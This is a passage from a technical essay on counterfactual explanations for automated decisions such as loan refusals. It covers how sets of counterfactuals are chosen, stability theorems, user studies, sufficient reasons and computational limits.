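With more criteria and continuous features, the opposite problem, too many counterfactuals, is more common. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, report that methods of this kind return tens to hundreds of counterfactuals, which they think is too many for most people, and leave the user to choose. They propose discarding the dominated candidates, then choosing the one closest to an ideal point, and Stefanowski repeats this solution in his 2026 article. Discarding dominated candidates cuts the number by about 80% on average.

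They automate the second step because they doubt that people without technical training could compare counterfactuals by plausibility and similar measures. But automating it brings back the weighing of criteria that the Pareto set had postponed. In the lender's table, the ideal point has one change and a distance of 0.1. {age} is 0.3 away from it on plausibility, and {income, debt} is one change away, so {age} is chosen. If the lender measured plausibility in units a tenth of the size, {age} would be 3 away and {income, debt} would be chosen instead. If the lender scaled both criteria to run from 0 to 1, the two would tie.

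Researchers often compare whole Pareto sets by hypervolume, the share of the space between the worst results and the set's own results. *P²CE* (2026) uses it for three criteria: the average change in the continuous features, the largest such change, and the number of changes. MAPOCAM, an older program that guarantees Pareto-optimal results, had a larger hypervolume than P²CE. But it tended to return unrealistic cases, and for a neural network trained on one credit dataset it took 100 seconds, while P²CE took less than one. Hypervolume measures how good a set is by the chosen criteria, not whether the applicant will find the options different from each other.

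### Different in what respect?

Laugel and colleagues reviewed 33 methods that produce several counterfactuals and found that they define diversity differently. In 24 of them, including DiCE, counterfactuals are diverse if they have different feature values. Three others vary the balance between criteria, as does the method by Dandl and colleagues, which is also one of the 24. The remaining six aim for different actions.

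Laugel and colleagues argue that people benefit only from differences they can see. Two counterfactuals that raise income by €8,000 and €12,000 have different values but amount to the same advice. A counterfactual from a denser region of the data may look no different to the applicant unless someone explains what density is. They therefore think that counterfactuals suggesting different actions serve recipients best, although most methods aim for different values. For developers debugging a model, different values may be more useful because they show where the decision boundary runs.

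Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues (2026), in *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge*, take the recipient's perception into account. The recipient says which values she would call low, medium or high, with gradual transitions between them, and their version of DiCE measures a counterfactual's distance from the original case on this scale. They also calculate the share of changed features for which her description would change. Suppose she calls both €30,000 and €35,000 a medium income. If a counterfactual raises her income from €30,000 to €35,000 and clears her debt, she will notice only the change in debt, so the score is 0.5. Bensalem and colleagues consider such counterfactuals potentially deceptive, because the recipient overlooks a change the model required.

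For images, a program can't just vary a list of features. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, note that earlier programs mostly relied on new random seeds for variety. Their program uses a lock to stop each new counterfactual from moving in the same direction as the previous ones. If the first counterfactual removes a person's bow tie, the next has to leave it on and might remove the hat. In their experiments, the program generated only one or two counterfactuals per image because few distinct ones were available.

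The order of the search matters if the lender's program locks each feature after using it in an explanation. If the program finds {income, debt} first, it can still find {age}, but then only the contract is left, and changing that alone isn't enough. If it finds {income, contract} first, it will report that and {age}. Either way, the applicant receives two explanations with no features in common, and where the program starts determines which two-change option he hears about.

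### Comparing the paths

These methods compare counterfactuals as end points, but an applicant has to make the changes step by step. {income, debt} and {debt, contract} both include paying off debt, so the 62-year-old can do that first, before he knows whether his employer will give him a raise. He would then have 9 points and could finish with either a raise or a permanent contract. DiCE would treat any two of the three options as equally diverse, so its diversity measure wouldn't show this advantage.

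Kacper Sokol and colleagues call the collection of all possible paths to counterfactuals the "explanatory multiverse". They compare the paths by their geometry, including where they branch, how far they diverge and whether they meet again. A path that keeps several counterfactuals within reach can be more valuable than a shorter one that commits the person to one early.

Paths can also show obstacles, such as the points the applicant would lose if he had to change employer to get a permanent contract. Laugel and colleagues describe an earlier method, FACE, which requires the whole path to run through regions with plenty of real data, so that the intermediate steps are realistic. *DCFO* (Amico, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work on outliers, which are data points that a system flags as unusual. One such program changes the case step by step and checks each path for feasibility,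 but it often fails to produce a valid counterfactual.

Comparing paths gives the explainer more to choose from, because two changes can be made in two orders and four changes in 24. Someone still has to decide which paths to show and how much to value keeping an option open.

### Why one answer can't always be stable

There is also a mathematical argument for giving a set. People with nearly identical cases should presumably get similar explanations. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that if each person gets only one explanation, then for some models no method can meet this requirement and also always give useful advice.

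In their setup, an explanation is a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each feature. A counterfactual provides such a list, *x′* − *x*. They call a method recourse sensitive if it points towards a change that works whenever one exists within the person's reach. It need not give the right size of change or the easiest option. They call a method robust if it is continuous, so the explanation never jumps when the case changes slightly. They prove that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. This holds for any limit on how far people can move.

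The proof is easiest to follow with one feature and approval on both sides. Imagine a lender that approves loans of €10,000 or less because they are small, and loans of €20,000 or more because they come with security. It refuses everything in between. Each applicant is willing to change the amount by up to €7,000:

| Amount requested | Could ask for less | Could ask for more |
|---|---|---|
| Over €10,000, under €13,000 | Yes | No |
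| €13,000 to €17,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Over €17,000, under €20,000 | No | Yes |

The explanation has to be negative in the top row and positive in the bottom row. If it never jumps, it must pass through zero somewhere in the middle row. But zero means "change nothing", and everyone in that row has a change that would work. So the explanation must either jump or leave someone without a change that works. The closest counterfactual jumps from asking for €4,900 less, for a person who requested €14,900, to asking for €4,900 more, for a person who requested €15,100.

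The conflict depends on how much people can change the amount they ask for. If they would accept a change of only €4,000, nobody asking for between €14,000 and €16,000 could get a loan, so the explanation could pass through zero there without depriving anyone of a workable change. If they could all change their request by €10,000, the lender could tell everyone to ask for less. The problem arises when some people can get a loan only by asking for less, others only by asking for more, and those in between by doing either.

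Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the conflict disappears in a simple classification task if the approved region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved cases passes only through approved cases. Each refused applicant then has one closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's details change. Linear scorecards with continuous features meet this condition, but decision trees and neural networks often don't. Exact ties for the closest counterfactual are rare in continuous data, but applicants near a tie are affected too. If requests were spread evenly over the refused range, a tenth of the applicants would be within €500 of the switch at €15,000.

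### How a set avoids the jump

Fokkema and colleagues suggest reporting many or all of the directions that work. They only sketch the idea, but the loan example shows how it could help. Suppose the lender gives everyone both nearest approved amounts. It tells the applicant with €14,900 "€4,900 less or €5,100 more", and the one with €15,100 "€5,100 less or €4,900 more". Both answers change gradually with the amount, and at least one is within reach of each refused applicant. Neither answer has to pass through zero, because the lender never has to switch from one to the other.

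This works only if the lender keeps options that some people can't use. Someone who requested €11,000 would also hear that he could ask for €9,000 more. If the lender leaves out changes of more than €7,000, the option to ask for more suddenly appears at €13,000, and the option to ask for less disappears at €17,000. The advice no longer reverses, but the set is still discontinuous under a strict definition. Fokkema and colleagues mention several definitions of continuity for sets, some of which would allow options to appear in this way.

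A set doesn't have to be complete to avoid the theorem. In another of their examples, a model with two features refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approves everyone on or outside it. An applicant at the centre is equally far from every point on the circle, and choosing any single point there would cause a jump. But three evenly spaced points on the circle are enough for a stable set. Every refused applicant is within a distance of 1 of at least one of them, so the lender could give everyone the same three counterfactuals. Rotating all three by any angle would work equally well, so stability doesn't determine which counterfactuals belong in the set.

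*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) generates a set of counterfactuals for each of two inputs, then measures how stable the explanations are. Its algorithm, which uses diversity to make the sets robust, did better than DiCE in most comparisons. So some diverse sets are more stable than others, even when every counterfactual in them is valid.

### What is left to choose

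Reporting a set can increase the number of possible answers. Ignatiev and colleagues found a median of 19 counterfactuals tied for the fewest changes. With 19 tied, a lender who reports one can choose among 19 explanations, while a lender who reports three can choose among 969 sets. Each set tells the applicant more than a single counterfactual would, but an auditor who wants to know why the applicant got that particular set has more alternatives to consider.

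Larger sets do make it harder to hide something. If the 62-year-old's lender has to report two of the four subset-minimal counterfactuals, it can choose from six pairs, three of which leave out age. If it has to report three, only one of the four possible sets leaves out age. If it has to report all four, it can't leave out age, though complete lists raise other problems.

Requiring a minimum number of counterfactuals helps less if the lender also controls the constraints. If it fixes age, it can report three counterfactuals without mentioning age. If a rule requires four, the only other valid counterfactual is {income, debt, contract}, which tells the applicant nothing new because it adds an unnecessary change to options he already has. Laugel and colleagues warn that many methods produce redundant counterfactuals like this when users ask for more.

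The diversity measure also matters. A rule that counts different values would accept three sizes of raise as a diverse set. A rule that counts different actions would not, but someone would still have to decide whether {income, debt} and {income, contract} are different enough. The advice would fit the applicant better if he set the constraints himself than if the lender guessed them. However, he might exclude his age because he can't change it, without realising that this also excludes the explanation he would need for a complaint.

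## What do people do with one counterfactual and with several?

Researchers have developed counterfactual methods much faster than they have tested them on people. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) cites a survey of more than 100 methods, only 21% of which had been tested on users at all. Very few experiments bear on how many counterfactuals to give, and they measure different things. If the lender sends the 62-year-old two counterfactuals instead of one, he may like the letter better, understand the scorecard better or have a better chance of getting the loan next time, but any one of these can improve without the others.

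### Applying again after a refusal

Upadhyay and colleagues recruited people online to act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills. The participant read a letter explaining the refusal, then chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star. The student needed to reapply successfully as soon as possible, because they were struggling to pay rent and risked eviction. Most courses ran in only some of the next three semesters, and the explanations did not account for this timetable.

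In the first experiment, 100 participants worked with two kinds of letter. One gave a counterfactual, the nearest set of star ratings that would have got the student in. The other gave reason codes, a ranked list of the three skills that mattered most, similar to the principal reasons American lenders give. In some tasks, the courses that the counterfactual called for fitted into two semesters. In the others they took three, although a different selection of courses would have got the student in after two.

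The third experiment, with 102 participants, replaced the single counterfactual with two. The results were as follows:

| | One counterfactual | Reason codes (experiment 1) | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful reapplications | 78.5% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters needed, advice fits timetable | 2.00 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters needed, only one of two fits | – | – | 2.13 | 2.34 |
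| Semesters needed, advice doesn't fit | 2.90 | 2.47 | 2.95 | 2.36 |

Students given one counterfactual were no more likely to succeed than students given reason codes. They also took longer when the advice didn't fit the timetable, with an effect size *r* of 0.61 (researchers usually call 0.5 large). The semester figures cover only successful reapplications, all of which took two or three semesters. An average of 2.90 semesters therefore means roughly one success in ten came after two semesters, while an average of 2.47 means about half did.

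Two counterfactuals raised the success rate well above the rate for reason codes (*r* = 0.51), but when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, the increase in delay was an even larger effect (*r* = 0.75). If the overall success rates also held for those tasks, about 4% of students whose counsellors had two counterfactuals got in within two semesters, compared with 46% for reason codes. The counterfactuals were therefore better for students unless they needed to get in quickly, for example because they faced eviction.

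These experiments didn't directly compare one counterfactual with two. Counterfactuals' lead over reason codes grew from about 1 percentage point to 16, which suggests that the second counterfactual helped. But about a third of that growth came from a lower success rate for reason codes in the third experiment, which also included a new kind of timetable.

### Why people followed slow advice

Upadhyay and colleagues think that people given a counterfactual focus on the goal it describes, in this case getting accepted, and give less thought to other concerns such as the deadline. Reason codes don't contain a plan, so participants had to make their own and considered the timetable as they did. The participants' comments support this. Most people with a counterfactual followed it closely, while those with reason codes mentioned time more often. If the most important skill was taught too late,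 many of those with reason codes turned to the next one on the list.

The second experiment suggests that more information doesn't necessarily help. It compared reason codes with a bar chart that also showed how much more one skill mattered than another. Some participants put more courses into the top skill because its bar was so long. When that skill was taught late, students took slightly longer to get in with the bar chart than with reason codes (2.62 semesters against 2.52, *r* = 0.27).

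Some participants may have been cautious. Following a counterfactual exactly guaranteed acceptance, while a faster plan could fail. The bonus was five cents for success after two semesters, one cent after three and nothing for a refusal, so a faster plan paid more on average if it had more than a one in five chance of working. But someone who took the role seriously might still have preferred a certain internship to a quicker but uncertain one. The experiments don't show how much of the delay came from caution and how much from overlooking the deadline.

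For the hardest tasks, the researchers also chose two counterfactuals that both took three semesters. Seven sets of courses would have worked in each task, and in the first experiment's hardest tasks one of the seven took only two semesters. If that was also true in the third experiment, two counterfactuals picked at random would have included the two-semester one 29% of the time. When one of the two did fit the timetable, participants usually found it and did better than with reason codes (*r* = 0.44). So the poor result depends on leaving out the option the student needed, which a real lender could easily do without realising it.

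Participants still liked the counterfactuals. When they saw both formats side by side, 74% preferred one counterfactual to reason codes, and 75% preferred two. They liked the exact numbers, which they said made choosing courses easier. Researchers who measured only satisfaction would therefore have favoured the format that made students in a hurry wait longer.

The participants were advising invented students, and the model was a simple formula with four features. A person denied a real loan might think harder about the alternatives. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative results still matter, because real applicants usually have more circumstances that the lender doesn't know about.

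### Twenty-three examples on one screen

*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct comparison of one counterfactual with several. The researchers recruited 112 people with little knowledge of AI or finance for a laboratory study in Paris and analysed the answers of 109. Everyone saw the same loan application, which a random forest trained on German credit data had rejected. DiCE had generated 23 counterfactuals for the application, each changing one or two features.

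One group saw a single counterfactual on a card, another saw all 23 in a grid, and a third saw the same grid with tools for comparing the cards. The tools included ratings of how feasible each change was and a button that showed only the most diverse options. Participants then marked 14 statements as true, false or "don't know", and rated their satisfaction.

People who saw several counterfactuals understood the explanation better and were more satisfied than people who saw one. The benefit of the comparison tools is less clear. The paper reports encouraging signs in participants' written answers that the tools help understanding, whereas Bove's doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique* (2023), calls the tools promising for satisfaction.

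The questionnaire may have favoured the larger sets. According to Bove, it covered what a counterfactual is, what would happen if certain details changed, and the fact that there can be several counterfactuals. Participants who saw 23 of them would almost certainly have noticed the last point. Participants also didn't have to choose a counterfactual and follow it, so the study didn't test whether 23 options would have helped anyone get a loan.

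### A range instead of a point

A lender can also convey many counterfactuals without listing them, by giving a range for each feature. For example, it can tell an applicant that any income from $412 to $1,013 would be enough, instead of telling her that she needs $854. The model approves every application that falls within all the ranges. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared such ranges with single points in an online experiment with 252 American adults.

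Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They answered 12 questions about loan applications, in which they had to pick the change most likely to get a refused application approved, predict the decision on a new application, or say which detail of an approved application would be most likely to lead to refusal if it changed.

| | Ranges | Points | Effect size (partial *η*²) |
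|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 9.24 | 5.46 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 18.33 | 13.49 | 0.20 |
| Confident predictions, out of 4 | 2.17 | 1.31 | 0.15 |

Partial *η*² is the share of the variation that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside, and researchers usually call 0.14 large. Ranges also increased satisfaction, with an effect of 0.16. People who believed they understood the system generally answered more questions correctly. Someone guessing at random would probably have got four or five right, so people shown points did only slightly better than chance.

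Of the 125 participants given a single point, 45 judged other applications by how close they were to it. This can fail because a nearby application may be on the other side of the decision boundary. Of the 127 given ranges, 59 checked whether an application's values fell inside them. Much of the advantage of ranges therefore came from letting participants read off answers that a single point doesn't contain.

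A range that covered his years with his current employer could have shown the 62-year-old that he might still be refused if he changed jobs to get a permanent contract. But a range around the counterfactual for debt and contract wouldn't show the role of his age, because it describes only one way of getting the loan.

VanNostrand and colleagues also mention two experiments about which single counterfactual to give. In one, people learned an abstract game faster from the closest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. In the other, about drink-driving, people understood the system better when the counterfactuals changed categories instead of quantities. So someone told about his employment contract might learn more than someone told about his income, even if both explanations are true.

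### Do longer lists overload people?

Several counterfactuals may overload people. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that user studies suggest that counterfactuals take extra mental effort to process, as psychologists had observed long before. A person has to keep both the real case and the altered one in mind, and each further counterfactual adds another altered case.

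The experiments so far show little sign of this. Two counterfactuals led to more successful reapplications than one, and Upadhyay and colleagues found this pattern whether or not people enjoyed demanding mental tasks. Even 23 examples produced better understanding and satisfaction than one. Participants given ranges took no longer to answer than those given points, although a range isn't really a list.

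None of these experiments gave different groups one, three, ten and 23 counterfactuals for the same task, so we don't know at what number people start to struggle. Five might have worked better than 23 in the Paris study. The counterfactuals in that study were also easy to read, since none changed more than two features, and participants could search and sort them. A list of GeCo's counterfactuals, which change most of the features, might be much harder to use.

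Format probably matters too. In the experiment on ranges and points, participants who saw number lines took about six minutes to answer the questions, while those who read sentences took just over eight. Both groups understood the explanations about equally well. Bank customers may therefore need more time to go through ten options listed in a letter than the same options in an interactive table.

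Overload could also affect what people do without affecting how well they answer questions. Someone with 23 options might understand each one and still choose badly or put off choosing. None of these studies measured how well people do when they have to act on more than two counterfactuals.

### What people conclude about the features left out

The evidence on what people infer from omitted counterfactuals is mostly anecdotal. In the third reapplication experiment, one participant received two counterfactuals that both took three semesters. They wrote that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", as though there were no other way to get in. A participant in the first experiment noted that a counterfactual shows only one example of a successful application, so other routes might exist. These comments don't show how many people notice that the list may be incomplete.

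Some participants also assumed that a skill mattered more if the counterfactual raised it by more stars. This is a poor rule because a feature with a large weight may need only a small change. In the model behind these tasks, one star in the most important skill counted as much as four stars in the least important. A participant with two counterfactuals compared them to work out which skills mattered. This comparison could be more informative, but it still depends on which two the explainer picked.

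Researchers could easily test this directly. They could tell one group only about the 62-year-old's debt and contract, give another group a second option that also leaves out age, and show a third group all four counterfactuals. They would ask everyone whether the lender would have approved a 59-year-old with the same finances. A fourth group could receive the single counterfactual with a note that other changes would also have worked.

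None of these experiments included that kind of question. The predictions that VanNostrand and colleagues collected come closest, but the published scores don't separate changes to features that the explanation recommended altering from changes to other features. So there is reasonable evidence that several counterfactuals can help people understand an explanation and act on it, but hardly any on whether they stop people from believing that an unmentioned feature didn't matter.

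## Could the explanation be all the minimal counterfactuals together?

For the 62-year-old, the complete list of subset-minimal counterfactuals fits into one sentence: he would have got the loan if he had been under 60, or with any two of €10,000 more income, no debt and a permanent contract. For other decisions, the list may be too long to read or compute, and a lender may object that it reveals too much of the model.

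### How long the list can be

No subset-minimal set contains another, because the larger one would include an unnecessary change. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that a collection of sets with this property has at most C(*n*, ⌊*n*/2⌋) members, where *n* is the number of features. That is the number of ways to choose half of the features, rounding down if *n* is odd.

This follows from counting the orders in which the four changes can be made one at a time. There are 24. {income, debt} comes first in four of them, because its two changes can come in either order and so can the other two. {age} comes first in six. No order can begin with two different sets from the list, because one would then contain the other and would not be minimal. Each order therefore counts toward at most one set. A set of two comes first in four orders, a set of one or three in six, and the set of all four in 24. Since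 every set accounts for at least four orders, a list can have at most 24 / 4 = 6 entries. The 62-year-old's list accounts for 6 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 18 of the orders.

The limit grows quickly, to 252 for ten features and 184,756 for 20. A simple scorecard can reach it. Suppose a lender scores 20 yes-or-no features, an applicant needs ten more points, and changing any one feature would add one point. Any ten changes would be enough, but fewer would not, so all 184,756 sets of ten are subset-minimal. Reading them at ten seconds each would take the applicant three weeks without a break, but "any ten of these 20 changes" gives him the same information. The number of counterfactuals is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to state, though a model that treats every feature differently may not allow such a short summary.

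Sperner's limit applies to the sets of features that change. If a feature has more than two possible values, each set can come with several combinations of new values, so even a complete list depends on which values the lender chose to consider before the search. Suppose the lender also considers a raise of €15,000, worth 3 points. Income alone is now enough, so {income, debt} and {income, contract} disappear from the list, leaving {age}, {income} and {debt, contract}. An applicant who could get a raise of €10,000 but not €15,000 loses two options he could have used.

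With continuous features, there can be infinitely many counterfactuals, and a complete explanation has to describe a region. The region is simple for the lender who scores only income and debt. The extra income divided by €5,000, plus the debt paid off divided by €2,000, must be at least 3. Fernández-Loría and colleagues keep the search manageable by testing only one replacement for each value, such as the average. The applicant then learns whether an average income would have been enough, but not how much income he needed.

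Ignatiev and colleagues propose describing part of the region around each counterfactual. Their explanations list the features that have to change, with their new values, the features that have to stay as they are, and those that can take any value. Suppose again that 2 of the 62-year-old's 7 points are for his years with his current employer. The lender could tell him that he would get the loan if he had no debt and a permanent contract, as long as he kept those years, whatever his age and income (within the values in the lender's table). This would have warned him against changing employer to get the contract.

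For tree ensembles, an average of 58% of the features were free to change. For neural networks, the figure was 22% even after a step designed to improve it, and the explanations listed about 19 features that had to stay the same, which is a longer warning than most people would want to read.

### Reasons for the refusal

A complete account can also start from the values that kept the applicant from getting the loan. The 62-year-old has three sufficient reasons, or minimal sets of actual values that guarantee the refusal:

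| Values that stay the same | What he could still change | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Age, income, debt | Contract | 8 |
| Age, income, contract | Debt | 9 |
| Age, debt, contract | Income | 9 |

He needs 10 points, so each set guarantees a refusal. The guarantee requires every value in the set. If just his age and income had to stay the same, for example, he could reach 10 points by paying off his debt and getting a permanent contract.

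Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that either list can be worked out from the other. The sufficient reasons are the sets that share at least one feature with every subset-minimal counterfactual, and that would lose this overlap with at least one counterfactual if any feature were removed. A set has to include age to overlap with {age}, and two of the other three features to overlap with the three pairs, which gives the three sets in the table. Applying the same procedure to those three sets gives back the four counterfactuals.

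This works because a set of values can't guarantee a refusal if the applicant could succeed by changing only other values. But if the set overlaps with every subset-minimal counterfactual, every successful change must alter at least one of the set's values.

The proof builds on Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. When a machine malfunctions, an engineer can identify groups of parts that can't all be working. A diagnosis must include at least one part from each group. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) shows that the same relationship holds when explanations use sets of values, such as "an income below €40,000", instead of exact figures.

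The two lists give very different impressions if someone merely counts how often each feature appears:

| Feature | Counterfactuals that change it (out of 4) | Sufficient reasons that include it (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 3 |
| Income | 2 | 2 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 |
| Contract | 2 | 2 |

Age comes last in one count and first in the other. As Ignatiev and colleagues point out, the features that can flip a decision alone are exactly those that appear in every sufficient reason. The Lending Club applicant with 15 explanations is a more extreme case. His loan amount and his income, which 13 of the explanations leave out, must both appear in every sufficient reason for his refusal. (This assumes, as that study did, that the only alternative to each actual value is the average one.)

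Counting sufficient reasons can mislead too. In the earlier example with the sufficient reasons {*x*₁} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}, *x*₁ appears in only one of them, but both subset-minimal counterfactuals, {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₁, *x*₃}, change it. Any feature that is sufficient on its own appears in just one minimal sufficient reason but in every counterfactual. Neither count measures how many points a feature is worth, since the 62-year-old's contract ties with his income and debt although it is worth half as much.

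### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, join all the sufficient reasons with "or" and call the result the complete reason for a decision. For the 62-year-old, it simplifies to being over 60 and meeting at least two of three conditions: having his current income, having debt, and not having a permanent contract. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows that the same formula yields the minimal changes. The complete reason resembles, on a small scale, the philosopher Peter Railton's "ideal explanatory text", which would contain everything relevant to why something happened.

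A complete reason covers one person's decision, so it may leave out much of the model. In an example from Darwiche and Hirth, a college admits people who passed its entrance exam and also have high grades, work experience or a previous application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are low. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and either had work experience or had applied before. His grades don't appear because they didn't help him. Susan was also admitted, but for a different reason, which was that she passed the exam and had high grades.

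Even so, the complete reason for one person's decision can expose how a model treats other people. Imagine a lender that judges applicants with collateral by their income, and applicants without collateral by whether they are under 60. (The rule has the same form as one of Darwiche and Hirth's formulas.) It approves a 45-year-old with collateral and a high income. There are two sufficient reasons:

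- She has a high income and collateral.
- She has a high income and is under 60.

The first shows that her own approval doesn't depend on her age. The second shows that the lender uses age for someone, because otherwise being under 60 would be unnecessary. Darwiche and Hirth prove both points in general. Changing only protected features, such as age or sex, can reverse a decision exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes at least one of them. If any sufficient reason for any decision includes a protected feature, the model makes a biased decision about somebody. All three of the 62-year-old's sufficient reasons include his age, so his refusal is biased by the first result.

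An incomplete list could easily miss the second reason. Darwiche and Hirth note that some earlier algorithms compute only enough reasons to reproduce the model's rule. The rule "collateral and a high income, or no collateral and under 60" already covers everyone the lender approves, so such an algorithm may never report the reason "high income and under 60".

Their method finds it in two steps. It starts with the model as a series of branches, here "if she has collateral, check her income; if not, check her age". At each branch, it adds the case where the applicant would pass either way, here "a high income and under 60". It then deletes every condition that relies on a value the applicant doesn't have, here "no collateral and under 60", which leaves the two sufficient reasons.

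For a model in a suitable branching form, the time this takes grows only in proportion to the model's size, even if there are exponentially many sufficient reasons, because the method doesn't have to list them one by one. But the model must first be converted into that form, which can make it enormous.

When features have more than two values, a sufficient reason may be narrower than it needs to be. "An income of €30,000" is true of the applicant, but "an income below €40,000" might also guarantee the refusal, and he would learn more from it. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a "general reason" that can produce these broader conditions.

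Nicholas Asher, Soumya Paul and Chris Russell argue in *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (2021) that complete explanations are often too complex for people to understand and take too much computation to produce. They would accept a partial explanation if it resolved what puzzled the recipient, but they warn that partial explanations can hide bias.

### Requirements that conflict

Even with a complete list of minimal counterfactuals, the applicant can't tell what would happen if something else changed as well. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish two requirements. The weaker one is that the new values flip the decision for this applicant when everything else stays the same. The stronger one is that every possible applicant with those new values gets a different decision from his original one.

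The 62-year-old's four counterfactuals meet the weaker requirement, but none would meet the stronger one if he could lose the 2 points for his years with his employer. He would then need changes worth 5 points, and the smallest sets that work in every case would be {age, income}, {age, debt} and {income, debt, contract}. All three contain changes that are unnecessary if he keeps his job, so a lender that wants to give reliable advice would send him a completely different list from one that wants to give the smallest changes.

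The stronger guarantee isn't always available. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can do all of the following for every model:

- give at least one explanation for every case
- use only values that are new to the person
- guarantee a different decision for everyone with those values.

The earlier example of a lender that distrusts high earners who ask for very small loans shows why. Neither "a higher income" nor "a smaller loan" guarantees approval, because the lender always rejects the two together. The lender has to drop one of the requirements, and most methods drop the guarantee.

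Amgoud and Cooper state nine axioms, or requirements, and identify seven combinations of them that no method can satisfy. One of the other combinations concerns fairness between recipients. A lender might want to send everyone it refuses the same non-empty list, containing only values that are new to each of them. But if it has also refused a 40-year-old with large debts, the list can't include being under 60, because he already is.

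The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual explanation, and nearly all existing methods produce the type with only the weaker guarantee. (Amgoud and Cooper call the new values "sufficient reasons", a different use of the term from the one above.) Another type lists values the person already has. Without them, the decision would have been different, whatever replaced them. These explanations are short because they don't list the new values. Based on research into what people prefer, Amgoud and Cooper think these explanations suit people best when they exist, though they didn't test this themselves.

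For many ordinary features, such as age, minimal counterfactuals don't exist. "If you hadn't been 62, you would have got the loan" is false, because a 61-year-old would have been refused too. The statement becomes true only if the lender replaces exact ages with two groups, "under 60" and "60 or over".

### How hard the list is to compute

Amgoud and Cooper show that finding even one counterfactual is NP-hard if the model can be any logical formula. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding a counterfactual can be much easier for particular kinds of model.

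For a single decision tree with yes-or-no features, a program can find all the minimal changes in time that grows only moderately with the tree's size, according to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021). It goes through every endpoint where the tree approves someone, notes which of the applicant's values would have to change to get there, and discards any set that contains another. So the list can't have more entries than the tree has approving endpoints. A tree for the rule that requires any ten of 20 changes would need at least 184,756 approving endpoints. There is no similar shortcut for listing all the sufficient reasons.

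For a points system, a program can find one counterfactual with the fewest changes by adding the changes that gain the most points first, until the applicant has enough. For the 62-year-old, it would change only age. Listing every subset-minimal set can still take a long time because there may be so many.

Tree ensembles are harder, but Ignatiev and colleagues managed to find all the minimal changes and all the sufficient reasons for 17,811 decisions from six public datasets in their 2020 study. The averages per decision were as follows:

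| Dataset | Decisions | Minimal changes | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4,414 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Spambase (spam emails) | 2,344 | 10.6 | 8.1 |
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 66.8 | 59.2 |

Finding all the minimal counterfactuals for a decision took about 17 seconds on average with the German credit data and less than three with the other datasets. The lists are far shorter than the theoretical limit. The German data has 20 features in its usual form, so a decision could have up to 184,756 minimal counterfactuals, but the average was 67. A lender could plausibly send an applicant two counterfactuals, or even 12, but 67 would be a lot to read.

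These figures count sets of features and ignore which new values the features take. When Ignatiev and colleagues included the values in 2026, some searches ran out of time, even though they covered only the counterfactuals with the fewest changes. Those may be a small part of a complete list.

The 2026 study also included neural networks, but didn't try to list all their closest counterfactuals, because their features were continuous and the lists could be infinite. For each of the 3,755 decisions, it did find one explanation specifying what must change, what must stay the same and what is free to vary. Half of these explanations took less than a tenth of a second to find, and the slowest took 28 seconds. But the largest network had only 1,121 adjustable numbers, and modern networks can have billions, so we can't infer much from these results about whether exact methods would work on modern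 networks.

Because the two lists are related, finding the minimal changes first and deriving the smallest sufficient reason from them is often faster than searching for that reason directly. The derivation requires finding a smallest set that overlaps with every minimal change. This is also NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice.

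### What a complete list gives away

A complete list makes it harder for a company to keep its model secret. If the 62-year-old knows that the four changes can only help him, he can use his list to predict the lender's decision for all 16 combinations of changes, including no change at all. He still can't work out the points, because the list would be the same if age were worth 2 points, the other changes 1 each, and he were 2 points short.

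Barocas and colleagues warn that people who collect enough counterfactuals may be able to reconstruct the model. With a linear model, one may be enough. For the earlier applicant, for example, when the lender counted €5,000 of income as equal to one year in the job, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance was about €2,250 more income and 8.6 more months in her job, or 0.45 units of income and 0.72 units of time.

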